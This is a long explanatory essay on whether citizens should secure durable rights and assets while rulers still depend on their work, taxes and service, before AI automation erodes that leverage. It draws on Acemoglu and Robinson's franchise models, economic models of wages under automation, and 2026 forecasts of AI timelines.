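# Securing lasting protections for citizens while rulers still depend on them during AI automation

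## The argument for acting while rulers still need people

Governments need people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out official decisions. Because people can refuse to do these things, or do them badly, rulers (whoever controls the government, elected or not) have had to offer something in return. Over the past two centuries, this has in many countries come to include the vote, public schooling and courts that hear complaints against the state. AI could reduce the pressure on rulers to offer these things, because a government that taxes automated companies and uses machines for policing has less to fear from a population that stops cooperating. Several writers have concluded that citizens should secure protections soon, while rulers still need their cooperation, and should choose protections that will last after that need ends.

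Leverage is the harm that citizens can do to rulers by withholding work, taxes, military service, obedience or votes. Votes differ from the rest because they matter only if somebody counts them and the loser leaves office, while a strike or a mutiny hurts a government whatever the law says. Much of the worry about AI concerns what would happen to elections once withholding the other things no longer hurt rulers.

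### What rulers need people for

Most governments depend on taxes that people pay out of their earnings, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this reason weakens as AI systems do more of the work and revenue comes from AI profits instead. They find two further checks in the army and police. A government cannot badly mistreat the groups it recruits from, because the recruits may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. A single officer can also refuse an order to fire. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both checks and help a state break up protests before they have properly begun. Clerks, inspectors and judges might also stall an abusive instruction because they apply the law with some discretion, and replacing them with machines that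 apply it exactly as instructed removes this check.

History gives this picture some support. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research on why elites gave up power. Governments extended political rights when they had to raise mass armies and when they needed taxes to pay for wars. Industrialists later wanted educated workers, though the benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and no single factory owner captured much of them. Von Knebel doubts that elites shared power simply because they feared armed citizens, since gun ownership and democracy barely correlate across countries. On this evidence, people's willing cooperation seems to have mattered more than their capacity to fight. He also warns that democracy is too recent for the statistics to support strong conclusions.

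A job does not by itself give anyone leverage. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that nothing would happen if every podcaster in the world went on strike. Borretti thinks a group needs both some material hold over the state, through work or violence, and the ability to act together. Medieval peasants grew all the food but had little say because they were scattered and illiterate. So if AI pushed people out of freight and manufacturing and into therapy, teaching and hospitality, they could lose leverage even while employment stayed high. Strikes in France are still effective although services make up about four fifths of its economy, and Borretti attributes their effect to the remaining fifth. The essay concedes that this theory is hard to falsify, because it allows democracies to look perfectly healthy until machines take over the last essential jobs.

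These dependencies would probably not end at the same time. A state might automate its tax office while it still recruited soldiers, or buy drones while its ports still needed dockers. Under partial automation, machines do some of the necessary tasks in the economy and government, and people still do the others. The window is the period in which AI has begun to replace people but rulers still need enough of them for citizens to have meaningful leverage.

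Citizens may lose the chance to secure protections before every job is automated. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that machines cannot do falls to zero in a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Wages are an imperfect measure of leverage, but if the two move together, workers would feel strongest shortly before losing their leverage.

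### Where the argument comes from

Ben Garfinkel's 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* set out an early version of this argument. For some five thousand years nearly every state was a dictatorship, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Garfinkel explained the change using the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Landed elites had good reason to fear voters, who could divide up an estate and farm the pieces. Industrial elites had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Refusing people the vote also became riskier, because crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains made unrest more damaging.

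Garfinkel argued that automation would undo both parts of this. Strikes and draft resistance would stop working. A population living on welfare payments would have more reason to vote for drastic redistribution, and elites would have more reason to prevent it. He was considering a timescale of centuries and did not claim to know what anyone should do about it.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argued that the danger is much closer, and compared it to what happens in oil states. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from a resource and hardly at all on taxing what its people produce. Such a government earns nothing extra by building a good school, so it has little financial reason to build one. Drago and Laine think advanced AI is more like oil than like the plough or the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital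 to develop, a few companies and states control it, and it yields revenue without needing many people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and somebody still has to pump it.

Oil states do not all behave alike, though. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. (*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 paper in favour of taxing AI use, lists Oman with Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as places where most citizens live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with Oman's figures.) Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference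 to rulers building welfare states where they faced a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, oil money freed rulers from needing taxpayers, and how they then treated citizens depended on whatever leverage citizens still had, which AI could also remove.

Norway is the other exception. It found oil after decades as a stable democracy with a competent civil service, and it has spread the proceeds widely. But by Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norwegian state revenue, against 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The Norwegian state has never been able to do without its people, so it can't show how a democracy would fare if its state could.

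*Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, extends the argument from government to the economy and culture. People could lose influence without anyone plotting against them, because companies and states automate in response to competitors doing the same. The paper distinguishes the control people exercise openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have merely because institutions cannot run without them. We have never seen open control operate without this influence, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it would not work well alone. They also point out that one remedy, state support for people whom AI has displaced, would make those people dependent on the state and give it leverage over them. The paper describes limits on AI's role as mostly stopgaps and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

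This diagnosis implies a deadline. Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that by the time a country sees that it needs large-scale redistribution, the owners of AI may be strong enough to escape taxation and everyone else too weak to make them pay. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies automating work, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the economy's need for the population as a whole ultimately "backstopped" democracy, and worried that the loss of this support had already begun. He presents his economic proposals, including higher taxes, as ways to gain time.

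There is less agreement about which protections people should ask for. A protection here means any right, asset or arrangement meant to keep citizens' interests safe from those in power. Drago and Laine suggest constitutional duties on governments to meet basic needs, and a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) with stakes in highly automated companies. A constitutional duty relies on entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote to amend it. Huang and Manning would spread ownership before the wealth concentrates. One of their ideas is to give every citizen a basic allocation of compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems.

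### Five premises

The case for acting now rests on five claims.

1. Citizens have leverage now.
2. Their leverage will decline over years and not all at once.
3. Publics can act before it has gone.
4. What they win can survive the loss of the leverage that won it.
5. Some protections survive that loss better than others.

Few people dispute the first claim. The TUC's *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* makes the point in its title. The TUC is a federation of British trade unions and has an interest in saying so, but most governments still rely heavily on their citizens for tax revenue, and even those funded by oil need human officials, police and soldiers. The second claim is a forecast, and forecasts of automation differ by decades. Drago and Laine expected in 2025 that people working with AI would stay ahead of AI alone for at least a few more years, and they wanted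 technology and policy to extend that period. They feared that society would realize full automation was coming and then undergo it within a single election cycle.

The third premise may be the weakest of the first three. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, argues that major American social contracts came out of conflict, when people already in trouble forced concessions from the powerful. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes and from populists who threatened something more radical. If that is how it generally works, people will organize after AI has taken their jobs, when a strike would give them the least leverage. They would have to organize unusually early to act while rulers still need them.

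People disagree most about premise 4. One view is that rights acquire defenders, habits and a legal force of their own. Once a right has existed for a generation, judges have built careers on applying it, parties have built majorities on it, and officials obey it without asking who would punish them if they stopped. A ruler who wants to abolish it has to persuade many others to take the risk, and most of them would rather keep a system they understand. Borretti lists this inertia as the most likely reason the essay's prediction would fail. The essay's example is retired people in Western countries, who no longer work but have more political power than any other group, because the people with the jobs and the guns do not want chaos. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic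 did not. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, more or less assumes that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, so it treats the remedies for disempowerment as political.

The opposing view is that rights last only while someone can punish their removal. Retired people live in states that still need their children, and oil democracies still need their workers, so neither case shows what happens when a state no longer needs people at all. On this view, habits and legal loyalties are real, but they belong to human judges, officials and soldiers, and a ruler who can replace those people with machines can replace their habits too. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to lose less by rolling back civil liberties as citizens contribute less. No law would have to be repealed. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft,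 interpret and carry out the law, until the result of a vote made little difference to what the state did. Drago and Laine argue that a regime that gave way out of fear, as oil monarchies did when they bought off their people under threat of revolt, can go back to repression.

The policies that follow from Premise 5 depend on which of these views is right. If people come to defend the rights they use, the best protection may be whichever one people start using earliest and in the largest numbers. If rulers respect rights only under threat of punishment, a protection has to leave someone able to punish them after most people's work has lost its value, such as citizens who physically hold compute or a foreign state with its own reasons to intervene. Actual proposals tend to have features that matter under both views. A wealth fund that pays every citizen a dividend creates millions of people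 who would object to losing it, but the government still controls the money.

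## What citizens' leverage consists of and how long it may last

Citizens can withhold their work, taxes, service and votes, and they can block roads and ports. AI would probably weaken each of these kinds of leverage at a different time, and which one it weakens first matters a good deal.

### What would end each kind of leverage

Workers lose leverage from withholding their labour once machines can replace them at short notice, even if the machines aren't doing the work yet. If AI could drive every train in a country but human drivers were slightly cheaper, the drivers would keep their jobs but lose most of their power, because the railway could respond to a strike by switching to AI at a slightly higher cost. Counting the jobs people still hold can therefore overstate their leverage.

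Citizens' leverage as taxpayers comes mostly from their work. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and employers deduct most of that before wages reach workers. An employee who wants to pay the government less therefore generally has to earn less. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, which would survive mass unemployment. Once a government can raise from AI companies what it used to raise from wages, it no longer depends on workers for revenue at all.

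Workers' savings also help pay for automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which the owners of machines and AI cannot at first finance further automation from their own income. "Breakaway" is the point at which they can. Forward-looking investors start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth using, because the wages that fund them may shrink. The result concerns finance, but a ruler who expected trouble from his soldiers could reason the same way and replace them before machines were any better at the job.

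Soldiers, police and officials lose their leverage once the ruler has enough machines that will carry out any order, and he may not need many. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler with a modest force of such machines might not need the support of the rest of the army. He might still keep most of his human soldiers, so the army's size would be a poor guide to how much he depended on it.

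A vote does not depend on the voter being useful, so it seems the safest form of leverage citizens have, but election results still have to be enforced. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that once output and military power no longer depend on population size, elites will have an incentive to unwind reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income for workers displaced by AI. He presents this as a tail risk, not a forecast. If it happened, voters would need someone else to force the losers of an election to leave office.

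Physical disruption might be citizens' longest-lasting form of leverage, since a person does not need a job to block a road. An automated economy could be easier to damage in some ways, because it would depend on a limited number of data centres and power lines. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when production is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great economic damage. But his example is someone misusing AI to hack the financial system, which only a few skilled people could do. Automated surveillance and policing would make disruption harder for everyone else.

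### One hundred tasks

Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally important tasks, of which AI does 90 and people do 10. How much output would the economy lose if all the people stopped working?

If every task is indispensable, it would lose everything, just as a factory with perfect robots but no electricity makes nothing. If more of one task can fully make up for less of another, it would lose 10 per cent.

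Economists describe the range between these cases with the elasticity of substitution, a number that is low when tasks are hard to swap for one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a value of 0.3 for the US economy. At any value of 1 or less, output falls to zero when even one task stops completely. A partial strike is another matter. With an elasticity of 0.3 and equal amounts of every task to start with, output as a fraction of its normal level is

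Y = (0.9 + 0.1 × h^(−7/3))^(−3/7)

where h is the fraction of human work that continues. If half of the human work stops, output falls by about 14 per cent. If nine tenths of it stops, output falls by about 74 per cent. So the people doing the last ten tasks could bring the economy down, but only if nearly all of them took part, and a government that kept half of them working would get through with something like a bad recession.

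Their wages would be a poor measure of this leverage. A competitive employer pays a worker roughly what one more worker adds to output, whereas a general strike removes all workers at once. In this example, people earn 10 per cent of all income, but a complete strike would eliminate all of it. If the people who used to do the other 90 tasks move into the remaining ten and double the amount of human work in each, people's share of income falls to about 2 per cent because their work has become so plentiful, yet a complete strike still stops all production. The wage bill equals the loss from a strike only where one task can replace another at a constant rate.

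The example also shows why leverage might last until late in automation and then vanish. If AI takes over the last ten human tasks one by one and each task is indispensable, a complete strike does as much harm with one human task left as with ten. Once AI learns the last task, a strike does no harm. If the tasks can instead substitute evenly for one another, leverage shrinks by one percentage point with each task AI takes over, and everybody can see the decline. Real economies are presumably somewhere in between, since they can manage without new advertising for a year but without electricity for perhaps a few days.

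Leverage may pass to a small group of workers long before human work stops being indispensable. Edhan and Hellman find that total labour income can shrink mainly because there are fewer jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. If those jobs are hard to learn, the few thousand people who can do them will be well paid, and a ruler can pay them even more, so it isn't clear why they would strike to protect everyone else's pensions. If the jobs are easy to learn, unemployed people can replace the strikers. In both cases, the public as a whole has little leverage over the government.

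Some of the leverage would also move to the companies that supply the AI. Carvalho expects them to be able to cut a country off from critical applications, which would be equivalent to a national strike. This power would restrain a ruler, but citizens could not count on the companies to use it on their behalf.

### What economic models predict for wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents the model that inspired the wage curve in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. The model divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine would need for each. As machines improve, they can do harder tasks. This raises output, which pushes wages up, but it also leaves fewer tasks for workers, which pushes wages down. Investment in more machines helps workers by making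 human work scarce relative to capital again.

Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling. In one calculation, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are very hard to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 per cent. In simulations where machines take over every task in either twenty years or five, wages collapse after about three years at the faster pace. In another scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that machines can't yet do. Wages collapse early, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

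During the slump in that last scenario, some tasks still require people, so on the model's assumptions a complete strike would stop production even while wages were at their lowest. Workers would look and feel powerless, but they would still have collective leverage if they could organize. High wages could also make people feel strong just before they lose their leverage, so people could not judge their leverage from wages alone.

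Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where automation leads if AI can in principle do all work and computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which an economy can leave at a fixed level and still grow. AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics, national security and policing, while his examples of supplementary work include hospitality, the arts and the work of judges. If he has sorted these correctly, AI will eventually do the state's coercive work, while courts might keep human judges even though the economy wouldn't need them.

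In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output in Restrepo's end state is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total amount of computing power, H is human work measured by the computing power it would take to replace it, and A converts computing power into goods. Compute and people now add to each other, whereas before they had multiplied each other. The damage from a general strike is therefore A × H, which is exactly what people earn, and it becomes a negligible part of the total as Q grows. Restrepo also shows that, if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. People could be richer than they are today and have no economic leverage at all. "In the AGI world, we would not be missed," he writes.

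Restrepo describes two ways of getting there. If computing power is the limit, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages move smoothly. If the limit is what AI is able to do, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's wages. The gradual path gives citizens warning, but it also leaves them in a weaker position than their wages suggest, because AI can already do some of their work and only a shortage of chips keeps them in their jobs. In Restrepo's model, chips go wherever they add most to output, but a frightened government could send them to policing first.

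Several economists doubt that labour's share of income must go to zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo directly. It treats checking AI's work as the real bottleneck, so people would still be needed to verify that work and accept liability for it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps Restrepo's setting but supposes that one essential physical task can never be automated. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lets automation create new tasks for people. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential and ask what happens to the last few per cent of tasks.

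| Model | Assumption about human tasks | Labour's final share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Machines can do all of them within 5 or 20 years | Falls towards zero |
| Restrepo | AI can do all of them, and compute grows without limit | Zero |
| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | One essential physical task stays human | Constant, equal to the weight of physical work in output |
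| *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* | New tasks appear, in varying numbers | About 40 to 60 per cent |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines eventually do all of them | Zero |
| Jones and Tonetti | The human fraction shrinks for ever but never reaches zero | A little under two thirds |
| Jones and Tonetti | 3 per cent of tasks stay human for ever | 100 per cent |

The surprising figure of 100 per cent follows from the assumptions, because machines make everything they can produce so cheap that almost all spending goes on the few things only people can do. Labour's final share therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI can do the last few tasks, and nobody has data on those tasks.

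Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of US business tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, while labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 per cent. This fits the idea that people can stay important until very late in automation. However, they got the automation figures by putting questions to ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic", and they label the paper preliminary.

### The position in 2026

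Labour's share of US income fell for decades before the present generation of AI existed, from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). A narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The narrower measure is lower because it excludes what the self-employed earn, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show a fall. *Resolving the automation paradox* also estimates that more automation would for now raise average wages while cutting labour's share. A smaller share is therefore weak evidence that workers have lost leverage.

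AI's effects on jobs are still modest. The TUC wrote in July 2026 that the predicted collapse of white-collar work had not arrived, that only one in six British firms was adopting AI, and that Ford had rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also reported no widespread displacement in the United States, but they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If employers are using AI instead of hiring people, the people they don't hire cannot put pressure on them by striking.

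Coercive work is less automated. Armies use drones and AI to find targets, and police forces use AI to search video, but people still command, maintain and supply these systems, and no state could yet suppress a hostile population without human police. Forethought said in 2025 that the coups it described would require AI far beyond what then existed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when AI could replace the people who do this work.

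### Short and long forecasts

Those dates differ by about twenty years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it couldn't have both. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI itself accounted for most of the increase.

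The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI will outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) said 2047. The same superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, so they evidently think AI will take many more years to progress from a day's programming to everything a lawyer or a hospital manager does. The AI Futures Project expects that progress to be quick, because it thinks AI that can do research will improve itself.

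Recent experience favours the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. The institute's panel also answered before METR published its estimate. But the AI Futures Project's dates change quickly and could move later again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months, and as late as August the same author gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

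### When a ruler could rely on it

These forecasts are all about what AI will be able to do. Citizens lose their leverage later, when rulers can rely on AI to do it. A ruler who needs riot police gains little from AI that replaces programmers. To replace the police, he has to buy, power and repair large numbers of machines, probably while competing with other buyers for the same chips. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost under $1 once mass-produced, but robots that could match people at all physical work still need significant technical progress.

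A ruler also has to trust robot soldiers before relying on them. Forethought imagines a government that buys them in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Forethought worries that they would carry out illegal orders, while the head of state would worry that they might refuse. He could hardly test in advance whether they would obey an order to commit a massacre. A cautious ruler might therefore keep human forces for years after machines could do the work, though a reckless ruler or one at war might not wait.

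As an illustration, assume that getting from the forecast capability to machines a ruler can depend on takes five years, though AI that designs robots and factories could make it shorter. The window would then close around 2032 on the AI Futures Project's date, after two US presidential elections, or around 2052 on the superforecasters' date, after seven. Both dates could come sooner for the police and army alone, since a ruler needs only enough loyal machines to intimidate the rest.

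Two elections might give citizens less leverage than they seem to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while elections, courts and legislatures kept to their usual timetables. The government elected in 2028 would then have to deal with technology that did not exist during the campaign. The paper concludes that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before that acceleration begins. On the short forecast, that leaves about a year.

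## Why temporary leverage calls for lasting rules and not promises

Citizens with a few years of leverage left could use it to demand money, such as a monthly payment to everyone whose job AI has taken. A ruler might agree, and might even mean it. But once he no longer needed their work or obedience, he could save money by stopping the payments, and they could not make him resume. Citizens who foresee this have little reason to believe him now. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it. The problem also hurts the ruler, who may face a revolt that a believable promise would have prevented.

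### Why elites gave poorer people the vote

In nineteenth-century Britain, a parliament chosen by the well-off gave the vote to poorer people, and taxes then rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the well-off extended the vote as a way out of the commitment problem.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor could overthrow the elite and take the country's wealth, although a revolution would destroy part of it. In most years they are too disorganized to try. In the occasional year when a revolt would succeed, the elite can prevent it in two ways. It can tax itself and pay the poor, up to the point where higher taxes would drive wealth into untaxed activities, or it can give the poor the vote.

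Paying the poor costs the elite less than giving them the vote, since the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. But the poor know this, and if dangerous years are rare, the few payments they expect won't match what they could gain from a revolution, so they revolt anyway. The vote works better because it changes who sets taxes in quiet years. Most voters are poor and will choose high taxes whether or not anyone is rioting, so the poor no longer have to trust the elite's promises.

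Surprisingly, the model implies that people who can threaten a revolt nearly every year are less likely to get the vote, because the elite would have to keep paying them and they can therefore believe its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state while Britain and France extended the franchise. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) restates the theory but treats the welfare state as itself a commitment, with Bismarck's social insurance as the prototype. The two readings don't fit together well. Bismarck would not have needed to bind himself if German workers were always a threat, so the second reading implies that their threat was less reliable than it looked.

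Governments now depend on taxpayers and staff every year, so their citizens are more like the German workers than the British ones. If the theory is right, a government could answer public anger about AI with benefits, and people could reasonably expect those benefits to continue for as long as the government still needed its citizens.

### A worked example

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that the most a ruler can transfer to citizens is worth 10 a year, and that a successful revolt would be worth 50 to them in total. They value a payment next year at 0.9 times the same payment this year. They have leverage now, and in each later year they will have it with probability q. The ruler pays only in years when they have it. His promise to pay is then worth

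10 × (1 + 0.9q/0.1)

which is 10 this year plus the expected value of all later payments. A vote that lasted for ever would bring 10 every year, which is worth 100.

| Chance of having leverage in a later year (q) | Value of the promise | Worth more than a revolt? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 19 | No |
| 0 | 10 | No |

A promise is enough when q, the chance that citizens have leverage in a future period, is above about 0.44. If AI ends their leverage for good, q is zero and they can count on only the first instalment of what was promised.

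The line at 0.44 is less sharp than it looks. Take q = 0.1, and suppose citizens expect to get the vote the next time they have leverage. A payment of 10 now plus that prospect is worth about 57 to them, which is more than a revolt, so a ruler could pay once and put off the vote. But if he always put it off, they would stop expecting it and revolt. Neither always granting the vote nor always delaying it is stable, so the outcome depends partly on chance. In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the result that separates the cases in which elites pay from those in which they give up power, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. In this example, delay stops working once q falls below about 0.07, because citizens are then too unlikely to get another chance. People who will never regain their leverage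 therefore have to insist on the lasting rule while they still have it.

### When a ruler can take the vote back

The vote is worth 100 only if it lasts, and in 2000 Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that nobody could withdraw it. They acknowledged that coups happen, but argued that excluding people from politics is costly once they have the vote and have formed parties. Reversal cost is the expense, disorder or lost support a ruler would face for taking a protection away.

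In the example, once citizens have lost their leverage for good, repealing the vote saves the ruler 10 a year, which is worth 100 to him. The vote survives only if repeal would cost him more than 100. If repeal costs less and he can do it next year, the vote is worth 10 to citizens today, the same as the promise.

In the model in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001), the rich can retake power in a coup. A coup destroys part of everyone's income for a year, so the rich lose least in a recession, when their incomes are already lower. They gain most in very unequal countries, where voters would otherwise tax them heavily. Such countries can move in and out of democracy for decades. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and restored it in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

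Automation could reduce what a ruler would lose by reversing a protection. If a coup is difficult mainly because dock workers strike and clerks stay at home, it becomes easy once machines run the docks and offices. A protection backed only by the threat of strikes would then fail when strikes stopped working. Citizens also need other deterrents, such as a foreign government that would retaliate or assets that the ruler cannot easily seize.

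Citizens might also do better by asking for less. Suppose repeal would cost the ruler 70. A vote that brings citizens 10 a year will not survive, because ending it would save him 100. A guarantee of 6 a year would last, because ending it would save him only 60, and it is still worth more to citizens than a revolt. But voters who can set taxes every year cannot easily promise to stop at 6. Acemoglu and Robinson find that the poor face this same commitment problem. They would like to promise low taxes to prevent a coup, but the rich may not believe them.

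Acemoglu and Robinson suggest spreading schooling or land in ways that are hard to undo as one remedy. If people start out more equal, voters have less to gain from heavy taxes and the rich have less to fear from voters. Attempting this is dangerous, because the rich may act to stop the reform before it takes effect. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

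*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) describes a solution in which the elite keeps the power to do as it likes but admits more people to its ranks. Each member then gets a smaller share of whatever the elite confiscates, so providing public goods becomes the better option. This doesn't require trust in anyone's good intentions. But the elite admits only as many people as it must to persuade everyone else to invest, and a ruler whose income came from AI would hardly care whether ordinary people invested.

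### Keeping the vote and losing its effect

Making the right to vote hard to revoke protects that right, but it doesn't guarantee that votes decide anything. The law grants formal, or de jure, power, such as a vote or a seat in parliament. Actual, or de facto, power rests on force, money or organization, whatever the law says. German men over 25 had the vote after 1870, but parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled how people in the countryside voted.

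*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) examines what elites do after they lose formal power. In its model, the elite and the citizens compete each year to decide economic policy. The elite gains strength by spending on things like lobbying, bribes or paramilitaries. Citizens can spend too, but there are so many of them that each gains little from winning, so they rely mostly on their numbers. How well they organize varies unpredictably from year to year. Democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' strength.

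Suppose that democracy adds 20 points to the citizens' strength and that each unit of spending adds one point to the elite's. The value to the elite of another unit of spending depends on the gap between the two sides, so when democracy shifts that gap by 20 points, the elite spends 20 more units to restore it. Citizens now have the vote and the elite is somewhat poorer, but economic policy favours the elite exactly as often as before. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, and it holds only under particular conditions. For example, if democracy also makes bribery or intimidation less effective, the elite recovers only part of what it lost.

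Acemoglu and Robinson get a stranger result when they assume that democracy is harder to overthrow than economic policy is to influence. In this "captured democracy", elections continue for a long time, but the elite gets its preferred economic policy more often than it would under a dictatorship. The working-paper version of *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (2006) explains why. In a democracy, the elite's spending buys both influence over policy and a chance of ending democracy, so the elite spends more. Citizens keep defending the system because they value democracy for its own sake. The claim that policy is worse for citizens than under dictatorship depends on a technical assumption about how citizens' strength varies, and without it capture may be only partial. The main historical example is the US South after the Civil War, where landowners kept a low-wage plantation economy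 going although formerly enslaved men had gained the vote.

In the worked example, capture means that the vote stays in the constitution but citizens stop receiving the 10 a year. The ruler avoids the reversal cost because he repeals nothing. AI could make capture easier by giving the elite cheap surveillance, persuasion and force, and by ending the occasional years in which citizens' numbers gave them the advantage.

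Acemoglu and Robinson find ways to break the pattern. If democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage, the elite stops trying to offset it and democracy becomes permanent. A smaller advantage can be enough if reformers also make influence harder to buy or reduce what the elite gains from controlling policy. A law that guaranteed everyone an income from AI but left one company in charge of the police's machines would do neither.

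### What the historical tests show

Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence consists mostly of national histories. They point out that riots in Hyde Park preceded Britain's Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. For the 1832 act, they quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey and make other errors in presenting the evidence. The 1832 act also fits their basic model poorly, because it left some 23 million people without a vote, and in that model a reform does not bind the elite if the poor remain a minority of voters.

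Statistical tests need a measure of how threatened an elite felt, which is hard to find because a successful threat wins concessions without a revolution that researchers could count. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutions in other countries as their measure. News of an uprising abroad could encourage radicals at home and frighten their government. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king saw revolution spread across central Europe and hastily made concessions to the crowd outside his palace.

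Aidt and Jensen compared the share of men who could vote in 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938 with the number of major revolutions elsewhere in Europe. One more revolution was associated with an increase in that share of almost two percentage points in the short run and around 30 in the long run. In a second analysis of a wider group of countries, one more revolution raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75 per cent.

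Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen controlled for anything that affected all of Europe in the same year, and gave nearby revolutions more weight than distant ones. The estimated effect of the revolutions became a little smaller and less precise but did not disappear. They also counted the liberal writers living in each country or in exile from it, which barely changed the result. The evidence that fear helped to extend the vote is fairly good. But Aidt and Jensen left cash payments out of their model, so they did not test whether elites granted the vote because nobody would have believed a promise of money. Frightened governments might instead have granted it because crowds were demanding it.

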